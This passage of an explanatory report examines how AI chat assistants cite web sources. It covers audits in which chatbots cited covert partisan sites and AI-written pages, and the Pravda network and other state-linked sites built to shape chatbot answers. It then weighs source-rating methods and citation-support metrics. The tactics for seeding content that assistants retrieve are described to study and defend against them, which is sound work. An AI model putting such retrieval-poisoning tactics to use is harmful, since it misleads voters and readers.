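| Grok | 7 | 29.2% |

With samples this small, chance could have shifted the results a lot. The 95% confidence interval is about 51% to 85% for ChatGPT and 15% to 49% for Grok. Those two probably differ, but the order of the five in between is unreliable.

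NewsGuard built its prompts around twelve sites it chose, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. The 48.2% rate therefore applies to questions on which these sites had relevant content, and the rate for election questions in general is probably much lower. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so an independent repeat of the audit would be useful. The central finding is still plausible, because a reader can check whether an answer names a site's backers without relying on NewsGuard's ratings.

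Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, so the imbalance need not come from a political preference in the models. The two shares add up to exactly the overall 48.2%, which suggests that no answer cited sites from both sides.

The names of two Alaska publications reveal little about who runs them. American Independent Media runs The Alaska Independent, which registered its website on 30 May 2026, and The Alaska Navigator belongs to One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans. Novaknown credits these facts to the Juneau Independent, a local news outlet that also had to explain that it had no connection with The Alaska Independent. An assistant could have found out who owned the publications by running a second search on the publisher.

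A second search would not have been enough to check the network that promoted McCann. NPR could not find out who ran it, even with help from VisionHeight, a digital security firm that had linked 37 sites to one another. Ten of the sites posed as local news outlets, each promoting a different Democrat in a competitive House race. A second site for each candidate published only opinion articles in the candidate's favour. The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee and one of the candidates denied involvement.

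NPR asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search 37 questions on 22 and 23 October, about five weeks after the sites went up. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, 17 of which linked to a site posing as a local outlet. NPR asked each question once, and with a sample this size, ChatGPT's true rate of citing the network could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 67%. When the reporters later ran one question five times, ChatGPT cited the Kalamazoo Beacon every time, but repeated the claim about McCann's "most detailed" plan in only some of those answers.

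Gemini cited none of the sites, though it declined to answer seven of the questions. Google search did not show them on its first page either, but earlier in October VisionHeight had seen at least one of them on that page, above Ballotpedia, an established election reference site. Google told NPR that it had detected a policy violation and acted on it, and that its AI features are built on its search rankings. Gemini may therefore have avoided the sites more because Google had removed them than because it can generally recognise such sites, especially as it cited partisan sites in 10 of the 24 answers NewsGuard examined.

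OpenAI responded that ChatGPT cites a range of sources so that people can judge for themselves. This policy is reasonable when readers can find out what a source is, but much weaker when professional reporters could not identify who owns the network.

NPR's evidence does not show that the Beacon's articles were false, and many of the sites linked to congressional voting records. Renée DiResta, a Georgetown University researcher who studies online influence campaigns, told NPR that it makes sense for campaigns to adapt their message for chatbots, but that posing as a news outlet is deceptive. She thought the operator should at least have disclosed that the sites were connected. Neither test measured whether the answers changed anyone's vote. In a Pew Research Center survey in February 2026, 13% of US adults said they got news from chatbots.

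### Pages that AI wrote

VisionHeight suspected that the operator of the 37 sites had used AI to fill them, because articles appeared in large batches. Text used to be the expensive part of imitating a newspaper. Now it costs almost nothing, so someone with a message to spread can justify covering many more subjects, and subjects that interest only advertisers are worth covering too.

To find out how often assistants cite AI-written text, Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. They could extract text from 19,154 of these, which they ran through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. Pangram classed about 16% of those pages as AI-written or probably AI-written. The share was 28% for Copilot, 15% for Gemini, 9% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT.

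The 16% is more likely too low than too high. Pangram flagged none of 200 human-written texts as AI-written, so false alarms are unlikely to account for more than one or two percentage points. But it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23%.

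AI-written pages can still be accurate. The pages that Pangram flagged included papers in PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical research, and the researchers did not test whether flagged pages contained more errors than others. When they checked 200 of the flagged pages by hand, they found no disclosure that AI had written any of them.

Even when a publisher gives a warning, readers can easily miss it. The assistants cited 28 AI-written pages from Factually, which describes itself on its homepage as an "AI-powered research tool" and admits there that accuracy is hard. Someone who follows a citation straight to an article may never see the homepage.

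Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, is the best-known AI-written source. Musk said his team had told xAI's chatbot, Grok, to go through a million Wikipedia articles and add, change or delete material. In January 2026 the Guardian tested GPT-5.2, then the model behind ChatGPT, and found that it cited Grokipedia. *ChatGPT and Claude found citing xAI’s controversial Grokipedia* (Çelebi, 2026) reports nine citations across more than a dozen questions. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* lists the Iranian government's ties to a telecommunications company and the career of the British historian Richard Evans among the subjects. *Is Wikipedia's End Near?* (Rahul M, 2026) describes the topics as niche and sensitive, the kind on which one would expect a data void.

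When an encyclopedia cites a weak source, it adds another step between that source and the reader. Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* counted 2.6 million Grokipedia citations to sites that Wikipedia's editors have judged unreliable, blacklisted or told contributors to avoid. These made up 6.0% of Grokipedia's citations, twice the share on English Wikipedia, and 42 were to the white nationalist forum Stormfront. If an assistant cites Grokipedia for a claim sourced to Stormfront, the reader sees a link to an encyclopedia and has to follow a second link to find the forum.

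An assistant can also mistake old pages for current ones. A Lawfare investigation, which Mike Masnick discussed on the technology blog Techdirt in August 2026, found that the encyclopedia Grokipedia had largely stopped accepting updates in April. Users' requests to add SpaceX's stock market launch of 12 June were still awaiting review. An assistant that treats a large encyclopedia as a reference work has no obvious reason to suspect that its pages are out of date.

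### State-linked sites for machines to read

Some governments' supporters also publish material to influence chatbots' answers. The Moscow-based Pravda network spreads false claims across many websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports NewsGuard's conclusion that the network aims more to influence chatbots' answers than to persuade human visitors. Lawfare describes a broader pattern in which state-backed outlets imitate legitimate media and pass a story from site to site to hide its origin.

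Claims from weak sources can reach an answer in two ways. An assistant may retrieve a page that makes the claim, and it will then often include a link that a reader or an auditor can follow. Or a developer may have collected the page as training data, and the model can then repeat the claim from memory without a link. Removing a site from search results stops the assistant from retrieving its pages that way, but does not stop the model from repeating what it learned in training.

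In a 2024 audit, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false stories from 167 sites posing as local news outlets. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who had fled to Moscow, created the sites. The chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their responses. Those models are now several generations old, and NewsGuard asked about stories it knew the sites had planted. Most people never ask about those stories, so the figure is a poor guide to how often ordinary users encounter Russian propaganda.

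It is also difficult to tell how much the targeting itself achieves. If an assistant repeats a planted story because nothing else on the web covers the subject, it might have repeated any other page on the subject, regardless of who wrote it or why. In that case, publishing reliable information on neglected subjects would help at least as much as tracking down the propagandists.

### Counting one origin five times

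As Goldman pointed out, a report that merely copies another adds no evidence. Copying can therefore make a claim look far better supported than it is, whether or not anyone means to deceive.

Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being true before anyone looks it up. Its odds, the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Suppose also that a site is three times as likely to publish the claim if it is true as if it is false. One report from that site then multiplies the odds by 3, to 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75/1.75, or about 43%.

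Now let five sites carry the claim. If they found it out independently, each one multiplies the odds by 3:

$$0.25\times 3^5 = 60.75,\qquad \frac{60.75}{61.75}\approx 98\%$$

If all five copied it from one author, the probability stays at 43%. An assistant that counts the copies as independent will treat a claim that is more likely false than true as nearly certain.

Even a slight suspicion of copying should take away most of that confidence. Suppose each site publishes the claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, which keeps the ratio at 3, and there is a one-in-ten chance that all five print whatever a single author gives them. The five reports together then multiply the odds by

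$$\frac{0.9\times 0.6^5+0.1\times 0.6}{0.9\times 0.2^5+0.1\times 0.2}\approx 6.4$$

instead of 243, and the probability is 62% instead of 98%. The drop is so large because five independent sites would all publish the same false claim only about three times in 10,000, whereas five sites with one author do so whenever the author does. When several obscure sites agree, the agreement is itself some evidence that they share an origin.

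The 37 sites in NPR's investigation probably had a common origin. Registry and certificate data showed that the operator set them all up on the same day and registered all but one within eight minutes. The articles don't include this information, so an answer that cited both of a candidate's sites would have shown the reader two publications in agreement, one offering news and the other opinion.

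PolitiFact found that Grokipedia's articles are often copied almost entirely from Wikipedia, so agreement between the two is usually not evidence that a statement is true. Disagreement is more informative, though PolitiFact found that Grokipedia tends to be less reliable where the two sites differ.

Neither NewsGuard nor NPR measured whether chatbots become more confident when linked sites repeat a claim, so the arithmetic shows only how much it would matter if they do.

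### Why the averages look better

The sites that assistants cite most are well known. Reddit, Wikipedia, Amazon, Forbes and Business Insider top *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)* (Ong, 2025), a list that the marketing software company Ahrefs keeps updated. Encouragingly, *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports that in October 2026 government health sites, research sites and regulators had climbed ChatGPT's US rankings, while sites that publish explainers had fallen. In the June study of voting questions, 95% of GPT-5.5's citations were to government sites.

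That last figure looks hard to reconcile with NewsGuard's audit, in which 71% of ChatGPT answers cited partisan sites. The products and dates differ somewhat, but the subject probably matters more, because every state has an official page about how to vote but none about which candidate cares most about affordability.

An average can hide this because few questions are thinly covered. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of questions fall into data voids and that half the answers to them cite a laundered source, compared with one in 500 answers to other questions. The overall rate is then 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.002, or about 0.7%. An auditor who sampled questions at random would find almost nothing wrong, but a voter whose question about a local race fell into a data void would have a 50% chance of getting an answer that cites a laundered source.

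AI systems rarely cite Grokipedia overall, but can cite it often in response to certain questions. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns* reports an estimate by the marketing firm Profound that Grokipedia accounted for only 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's citations, and Ahrefs' *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* reports that Wikipedia received about 70 times as many citations. Yet the Guardian found nine citations to Grokipedia by asking little more than a dozen well-chosen questions.

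The choice of questions affects even the large counts. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* quotes an Ahrefs finding that Grokipedia appeared in 263,000 of ChatGPT's answers to 13.6 million prompts, or 1.9%. Profound's estimate is lower partly because it measures the share of citations, and each answer has many. But even at 15 citations per answer, Ahrefs' figure would be about 0.13% of citations, several times Profound's, so the two firms were presumably tracking different prompts.

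AI-written pages are also concentrated among rarely cited sites. In the study by Allaham and Diakopoulos, the 25 most-cited sites received 23.8% of citations but accounted for 2.9% of the AI-written pages. If those sites also supplied about 24% of the pages, roughly 2% of their pages were AI-written, compared with 20% of pages from other sites. The assistants cited 59% of all sites only once. An auditor who checked only the 25 most-cited sites would learn little about the other three-quarters of citations.

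The averages are also unstable. *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, 2026) reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT's citations to major publishers had fallen by up to 90%, although the publishers' Google rankings had held steady. A favourable result from October may therefore be a poor guide to results in December.

Existing source ratings don't cover most of the sites that appear in AI search results. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) compared the sites in Google's AI Overviews with a database that rates more than 9,200 media sources and found a match for only 18.7% of the sites. Some of the rest are shops, agencies and other sites that a media database would not cover, but a five-week-old imitation of a local news site is also unlikely to have a rating.

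## Rating the sources: experts, crowds and algorithms

A source rating is a score or label for a publisher's reliability, given by experts, volunteers or software. An assistant could use it to choose pages, and a reader could use it to judge a citation. The Kalamazoo Beacon would be hard for any method to rate, because its articles may all have been true even though it promoted a single candidate and hid its owner.

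### Checklists

NewsGuard pays journalists to check news sites against nine criteria. Under NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, a site gets either all the points for a criterion or none:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish seriously false or misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects its errors | 12.5 |
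| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Says who is in charge | 5 |
| Names its writers | 5 |

A site that scores below 60 gets a label advising caution. If a site seems likely to fail a criterion, the analyst asks the publisher for comment. At least one senior editor and the company's co-CEOs then review the result.

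A site like the Beacon might print only accurate stories, all favouring one candidate, carry no advertisements and name no owner, editor or writer. It would lose 17.5 points for withholding the names. NewsGuard also lists undisclosed advocacy as a reason to fail a site on responsible reporting and on separating news from opinion, so the site would lose another 30.5. It would score 52 and get the caution label. An analyst might judge some of these criteria differently, but the checklist can flag a covertly partisan site even when all its stories are accurate.

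Media Bias/Fact Check, a small American website that has rated thousands of outlets, uses a weighted average. Its reviewers read at least ten headlines and five full stories, then score the outlet from 0 (best) to 10 (worst) on four counts. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology* combines them as

$$0.40\times\text{failed fact checks}+0.25\times\text{sourcing}+0.25\times\text{transparency}+0.10\times\text{one-sidedness}$$

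An outlet with scores of 4, 6, 7 and 6 gets 5.45, which means "Mixed". Under the formula alone, the imaginary partisan site might get 0, 3, 10 and 10, for a total of 4.25, or "Mostly Factual". It would probably still get a low credibility rating, because reviewers can class an outlet as "Questionable" when they can't establish who owns or edits it, and every "Questionable" outlet automatically gets that rating.

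### Volunteers and crowds

Wikipedia's editors keep a list of "perennial sources", publishers whose reliability they have repeatedly debated. Based on those debates, they give each publisher a label such as "generally reliable", "generally unreliable" or "deprecated", which tells editors not to cite the publisher in most circumstances. Labels can differ by subject, so Fox News has one entry for politics and science and another for the rest of its reporting. A site as new as the Beacon would not be on the list, because editors would not have had time to debate it.

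Ordinary readers can also rate sites. Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, quotes researchers who consider crowd ratings generally reliable for telling good news sites from bad ones. The researchers warn, however, that nobody has yet shown that these ratings resist manipulation. The obvious threat is a Sybil attack, in which one person creates many false identities. Someone who can register dozens of websites, as the Beacon's operator did, can presumably open dozens of accounts.

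The same researchers proposed giving a site credit for having a politically mixed audience, which is harder to fake. They tested the idea on 3,765 news sites, using the browsing records of 6,890 US residents. The method can't help with a site that reaches people only through assistants, because the site has no human visitors.

### Counting links

PageRank, which Google's founders published in 1998, rates a page by the links that point to it. A link counts for more if it comes from a page that itself has a high score, and for less if that page has many other links. For a web of *N* pages, the score of page *p* is

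$$PR(p)=\frac{1-d}{N}+d\sum_{q\to p}\frac{PR(q)}{L(q)}$$

The sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*, *L(q)* is the number of links on *q*, and *d* is usually 0.85. A page's PageRank is the share of time someone would spend on it if they clicked links at random 85% of the time and jumped to a random page the other 15%.

A new page without incoming links scores 0.15/*N*, or 15% of the average. If its owner sets up 36 more pages that each link only to it, each one adds 0.85 × 0.15/*N*, and the new page's score rises to about 4.7/*N*, nearly five times the average. Search engines have fought such link farms for decades. Even links made in good faith measure how much attention a page gets, not how accurate it is.

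### Knowledge-Based Trust

In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues proposed that Google rate a site by whether the facts it states are true. Their software extracts simple statements from web pages, such as that Barack Obama's nationality is American. Judging accuracy this way is circular, because a site is accurate if its facts are true, and a fact is more likely to be true if accurate sites state it. The software therefore starts with a guess, such as that every site is 80% accurate, and then alternately updates its estimates of which facts are true and how accurate each site is.

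In the simplest version of the method, each fact has one true value and *n* possible false ones. A site *w* with accuracy *A<sub>w</sub>* has a vote with the weight

$$\frac{n\,A_w}{1-A_w}$$

The support for a value is the product of the weights of all the sites that state it. A value that no site states has a support of 1. The probability that a value is true is its support divided by the total support for all possible values. Each site's new accuracy is the average probability of the values it states.

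Suppose three sites describe a tram line, and each fact has ten possible false values:

| Fact | Newspaper | Guidebook | Blog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year the line opened | 1998 | 1998 | 1996 |
| Number of stops | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Length in kilometres | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Trams in the fleet | 20 | (not stated) | 26 |

At 80% accuracy, every vote has a weight of 10 × 0.8/0.2 = 40. Together, the newspaper and the guidebook give 1998 a support of 40 × 40 = 1,600. The blog gives 1996 a support of 40, and nine other years have a support of 1 each. So the probability of 1998 is 1,600/1,649, or 97%. The newspaper and the blog give different figures for the size of the fleet, with equal support, so each figure has a probability of 45%.

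The newspaper's new accuracy is the average of 97%, nearly 100%, 97% and 45%, or 85%. The guidebook rises to 98% and the blog falls to 37%. In the next round the newspaper's vote weighs about 56 and the blog's only 6, which breaks the tie:

| Round | Fleet is 20 | Fleet is 26 | Newspaper's accuracy | Guidebook's accuracy | Blog's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 85% | 98% | 37% |
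| 2 | 79% | 8% | 95% | 100% | 27% |
| 3 | 93% | 2% | 98% | 100% | 25% |

The method has settled a disagreement between two sites by looking at their records on other questions.

If a fourth site copies everything from the blog, the vote on the opening year and the length is tied at two against two. The guidebook doesn't give the fleet size, so the blog and its copy outvote the newspaper on that, and the probability of 26 trams is 97%. After one round, the blog and its copy are rated at 74%, the guidebook at 67% and the newspaper at 51%. The blog's higher rating breaks the other ties in its favour. The probability that the line opened in 1996 rises to 80% in the second round and 99% in the third. The algorithm is then judging the other sites by how well they agree with the blog, which is the least accurate site.

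The method fails here because it treats the sites as independent. Dong and colleagues knew of ways to detect copying, but in 2015 making them work for billions of web sources was still an open problem. They could also set each site's starting accuracy by comparing the site's claims with Freebase, a database of known facts. If Freebase had the right opening year, the blog and its copy would both start with low accuracy, but this wouldn't help with a city council race, which no such database covers.

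On real pages, the method also has to account for extraction errors. In an example from the paper, four pages give Obama's nationality as American and two as Kenyan, but five extraction programs of varying quality return each answer 12 times. By estimating how reliable each program is, the full method recovers what is on the pages and puts the probability of "American" at 99.5%.

The researchers applied Knowledge-Based Trust to 2.8 billion extracted statements and obtained usable scores for 5.6 million websites. They manually checked 100 of the sites that scored above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, and all 15 were in the bottom half for Knowledge-Based Trust. The method can therefore find good sources that few people link to, which would help small local papers.

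It would also give the Beacon a high score if the site described voting records and policies accurately. It doesn't lower a site's score for leaving out facts or hiding who funds the site.

### How far the experts agree

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings together covering 11,520 news sites. The raters used different criteria but put sites in a broadly similar order, with correlations between pairs of sets ranging from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When the researchers filled in the missing ratings statistically, one underlying score explained 68% of the variation in the ratings.

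The raters agree less about where "unreliable" begins. On a scale from 0 to 1, Fox News got 0.57 from NewsGuard, 0.58 from Media Bias/Fact Check, 0.61 from the rating company Ad Fontes Media and 0.48 from a group of professional fact-checkers. An assistant that excluded everything below 0.60, NewsGuard's usual cut-off, would use Fox News only if it relied on the Ad Fontes rating. Common Dreams, a left-wing site, got 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 from the fact-checkers.

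Some of the agreement between raters may come from shared evidence. Media Bias/Fact Check counts failed checks by outside fact-checking organisations, which other raters may also consult. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a bias common to all the raters would remain in the combined score.

### What assistants cite

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, applied the combined ratings to 366,087 citations from real users' conversations with 12 models between March and May 2025. High-quality outlets received 96.2% of the rated news citations from OpenAI's models, 92.2% from Google's and 89.7% from Perplexity's.

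These figures cover only about 7% of the assistants' citations, because news outlets received 9% of all citations and 81% of those went to outlets with a rating. The threshold for "high quality" was also low, at 0.5. Fox News, at 0.53 in the combined ratings, would pass it.

In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, neither the quality nor the political leaning of the outlets had a detectable effect on which answer users preferred. Tuning an assistant to please users would therefore do little to make it cite better sources.

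Harder questions produce worse sources. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, took 100 claims that fact-checkers had already examined, on subjects such as health and the war in Ukraine. They put these to four assistants, sometimes as a sceptic and sometimes as a believer looking for confirmation. They rated the cited sites mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check's data and left out unrated ones:

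| Assistant | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Sources per chat | Chats with a disinformation source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 6 | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 8 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 20 | 15% |

Most of the remaining sources fell between credible and non-credible. Even at a 2% rate, GPT-5 cited so many pages that about one chat in seven included a disinformation site. On the war in Ukraine, the four assistants cited such sites about 130 times, and roughly three-quarters of those citations were to outlets with ties to Russian propaganda. Three of the four assistants gave believers slightly more non-credible sources than they gave sceptics, but the differences were within the margin of error.

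GPT-5 came last for credible sources in that test but first in *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *SourceBench* gave 100 everyday questions to 12 systems, including Google search and three search tools made for AI, and collected 3,996 cited pages. A language model then graded each page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including relevance, factual accuracy, neutrality and openness about ownership. GPT-5 scored 89.1 out of 100 overall and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 83.4. The other ten, including Google search, scored between 78 and 82.

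The two studies used different kinds of questions and measured quality differently. GPT-5's mode, a setting many users never change, may also matter. In Vykopal and colleagues' test, 86% of its sources were credible in its slower "thinking" mode and 70% otherwise.

SourceBench's main advantage is that it grades individual pages, including those on sites that no expert has rated. Its lower rankings are fragile, though, because third and last place are only about 0.18 points apart on the five-point scale. On the 45 pages that two graduate students also graded, the model's marks differed from theirs by 0.4 to 0.9 points on average, depending on the quality being graded. Averaging over hundreds of pages removes random errors but not a consistent preference for one kind of page. One of the SourceBench researchers is affiliated with Gensee, whose search tool came third.

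Systems that scored well for their sources did not always give good answers, much as in NewsBench. GPT-4o ranked fourth for its sources but had the lowest score of nine systems on questions that required combining several facts.

### Ratings that a model has learned

A model may rate some publishers as more credible than others even if nobody gives it a rating. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They made screenshots of six articles on dull subjects such as reservoir repairs, changed only the newspaper's name at the top, and asked whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gave "yes" over "no" a probability of about 99.8% for the New York Times and 1% for the National Enquirer. Its ranking of eight outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's, but with so few outlets,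 the true figure could be anywhere from 0.26 to 1.

To find where this judgement forms, the researchers ran the model on two screenshots and copied its internal state at one layer from the first run into the second. Copying at the early layers had no effect. From layer 19 of 28 onward, the answer began to follow the first screenshot. In a second family of models, the change happened at about the same relative depth.

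The researchers then varied the articles. Some versions named their sources and cited public records, while others gave the same facts with anonymous sources and sensational wording. Badly sourced articles under a prestigious outlet's name still got a "yes" about 83% of the time, compared with only 27% for well-sourced articles under a tabloid's name. The outlet's name had 1.8 times as much influence as the quality of the sourcing, and it outweighed the sourcing in five of the seven models tested. A web address alone had a similar effect in four of them, but the journalist's name did not outweigh the sourcing in any.

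This result is less serious than it sounds, because the question was about the *source*, and a reader who knows the New York Times should take its reputation into account. The models were also small, not those behind the major assistants. It is more worrying that the models could recognise good sourcing when asked about it directly but gave it less weight than the outlet's name. Telling them to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the effect by 89%.

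Learned ratings share some of the weaknesses of published ones and add others. The Qwen model ranked the Daily Mail above the Daily Mirror, while Media Bias/Fact Check ranks them the other way round, and a publisher has nowhere to appeal against such a mistake. Anyone can put a trusted name on a fake page. Liao and Cao cite earlier research in which language models were less likely to rate obscure outlets, so a model may have little basis for rating a site like the Beacon except a name that sounds like a newspaper's.

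### NewsGuard's scores beside ChatGPT and Gemini answers

NewsGuard (2026) announced in May that its paid browser extension now adds a score beside each source that ChatGPT or Gemini cites. If ChatGPT cites the Russian state news agency TASS, for example, a subscriber sees a score of 15 out of 100 and a warning. OpenAI and Google did not build these scores into their assistants. According to Mozilla's page for the Firefox version, the extension needs permission to read the user's data on all websites.

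The scores appear only after the assistant has chosen its pages and written its answer, so they can warn a reader but can't improve the answer. They also don't cover pages that the assistant used without citing. The extension has scores for more than 13,000 sites. The company's larger figure of 35,000 also includes podcasts, television networks and other kinds of source.

### Judging an article by its publisher

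Good newspapers sometimes publish bad articles, and unreliable sites often reprint accurate ones from news agencies. *NewsGuard Leaves USA Today's Perfect Score Unchanged* (2022), published by the conservative media-criticism group NewsBusters, objected that USA Today kept its score of 100 after withdrawing more than 20 articles because a reporter had fabricated sources. The score can reasonably be defended because NewsGuard rates a publisher's general practices and gives credit for dealing with errors openly, but it would not have helped anyone who read one of those articles before the paper withdrew it.

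Rating articles directly takes a lot of work. Ad Fontes Media has analysts rate individual articles and episodes, then combines the ratings into a score for each source. Its *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* reports 82,300 such ratings by December 2024, spread over about 4,000 publications, podcasts and programmes. That is an average of about 20 each, fewer than the number of articles a large newspaper publishes in a day. A reader of a new article therefore still has to rely on ratings of older ones.

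An assistant could instead start with the publisher's rating and adjust it for problems in the article itself. The rating would still count for a lot, but so would the problems. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of a publisher's claims are true, which is odds of 19 to 1. An article has no named source, which is four times as common among the publisher's false claims as among its true ones. The odds that the article's claim is true then drop to 4.75 to 1, or about 83%.

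### New and local outlets

Raters need time to reach a new site, and some ratings also directly favour large, old sites. Media Bias/Fact Check's overall credibility score gives up to four points for factual reporting, three for low bias, two for traffic and one for being at least ten years old. A new local paper with a "High" factual rating and a slight political lean would get 5 points (medium credibility), while a large, old newspaper with the same record would get 8 (high credibility).

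An assistant that excluded every unrated site would have avoided the Beacon, but it would also have excluded honest new papers and most of the web. Local outlets often do well when they are rated. NewsGuard's *Pennsylvania News Integrity Report* found 70% of the outlets it analysed in that state highly credible.

Software could do a first check on the rest. *Evaluation of Reliability Criteria for News Publishers* (2024) had a language model apply such criteria to articles. The model agreed with human annotators on whether an article opened with the facts and whether it attacked someone. Agreement was fair on harder matters such as bias and sensational language. For the Beacon, even simpler checks might have been enough: the age of the site, whether it names an owner, and whether all its articles promote the same person. An operator who knew about the checks could get past them by inventing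 an owner and adding some sports results, but that would take more work.

### Who chooses the criteria

NewsGuard was in a political dispute almost from the start. Nieman Lab (2018) reported that Fox News failed three of NewsGuard's nine criteria, on corrections, ownership and who is in charge, but passed the one on repeatedly publishing false content. With today's weights, those results would give a score of 75, or "Generally Credible". Someone who gave disclosing ownership as much weight as telling the truth would get a lower score from the same findings.

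Ratings also differ by political leaning. Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data* counts 1,231 right-leaning and 527 left-leaning sources with low credibility, so an assistant that filtered by these ratings would exclude more than twice as many sources on the right. The counts alone don't show whether the raters are biased, more unreliable sites are on the right, or both. Yang found that right-leaning outlets already receive very few of the assistants' news citations, between 0.3% and 1.2%, compared with 14.5% to 26.3% for left-leaning ones.

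Raters with different methods broadly agree, which is some evidence that no one of them is simply pushing its politics, though they could all share a bias. Much of the dispute is about how to combine the criteria into a score, and an assistant could avoid that part by reporting each finding separately. People of any politics can check the statement "This site does not name its owner", and for the Beacon it would have been more useful than a score of 52.

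### Depending on one rater

According to *News Reliability Ratings*, technology platforms, news aggregators, AI providers and advertising companies use NewsGuard's scores. A publisher that NewsGuard rates wrongly could therefore lose readers, advertising and citations at the same time. A government, large customer or publisher that managed to influence NewsGuard would influence all of these services.

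Researchers depend on a few raters too. Media Bias/Fact Check cites a count of 372 scholarly papers that refer to it, and both Vykopal and colleagues and Liao and Cao used it as their benchmark. Yet according to an earlier version of its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it had three volunteers and no paid employees at the time.

Using several raters reduces the risk that a result depends on one organisation's definition of an unreliable site. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* used both NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check for this reason. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* combines existing ratings for 24,000 sites in more than 100 countries.

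But commercial terms can prevent ratings from being combined. NewsGuard did not allow Lin and colleagues to publish combined scores that included its ratings, so they left it out, although it had rated more sites than any of the other five. Combining ratings also helps least with small sites, because raters mostly overlap on well-known ones. If only one organisation has rated a site, the "consensus" is that organisation's opinion, perhaps supplemented by statistical estimates.

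## Whether a citation supports the claim it is attached to

Readers take a link after a sentence to mean that the page behind it backs the sentence up. A publisher's rating can't establish that, because an article in an excellent newspaper may not mention the point at all. Suppose the assistant's answer about the tram says that the extension will cost 240 million and links to a local newspaper. Four tests apply to that citation:

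1. **The link works.** The address leads to a real page.
2. **The page is relevant.** The article is about the tram extension, and not, say, bus fares.
3. **The page supports the claim.** The article gives 240 million as the cost of the extension.
4. **The assistant took the claim from the page.** It got the figure by reading the article. It did not recall the figure from training data and add the link afterwards.

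The tests get harder in that order. Software can check a link in seconds, and a person or a model can compare a sentence with a page. The last test requires experiments on the model, because the finished answer looks the same whether or not it passes. Many papers use "faithfulness" to mean the third test, but here it has its strict sense and means the fourth.

### Recall and precision

Researchers usually measure how well citations support claims with two numbers. Citation recall is the share of an answer's claims that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support the claim they are attached to. Both go back to 2023, when Liu and colleagues used them to audit early AI search engines and Gao and colleagues built automatic versions into ALCE, a benchmark for answers with citations.

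Here is how the two numbers work for an answer with ten claims and ten citations:

| Claims | Citations | Claims fully supported | Citations that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | One each, all sufficient | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | Two, each backing half the claim | 1 | 2 |
| 7 to 9 | One each, none backing the claim | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | None | 0 | 0 |
| **Total: 10** | **10** | **6** | **7** |

Recall is 6/10, or 0.6, and precision is 7/10, or 0.7. Neither number is very informative without the other. Deleting the three useless citations would raise precision to 1 without supporting any more claims. Attaching all the pages to every claim could raise recall, but most of the added citations would be useless and precision would fall.

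Both numbers also treat every claim as equally important. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how long a character called Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer's precision could be perfect even though all five of its citations are attached to the words "novel" and "the choice", and none to "three months", the only thing the user wanted to know.

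### How researchers measure support

Recent studies automate citation checking because nobody can read tens of thousands of cited pages. The procedure has four steps, and each introduces its own errors.

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) used a language model to split each answer into single-fact claims and replace pronouns with names, so that each claim made sense alone. Two people checked 1,379 of these claims and found only 24 faulty ones, but they also found that the model had left out 273 facts, about one in six of those in the answers.

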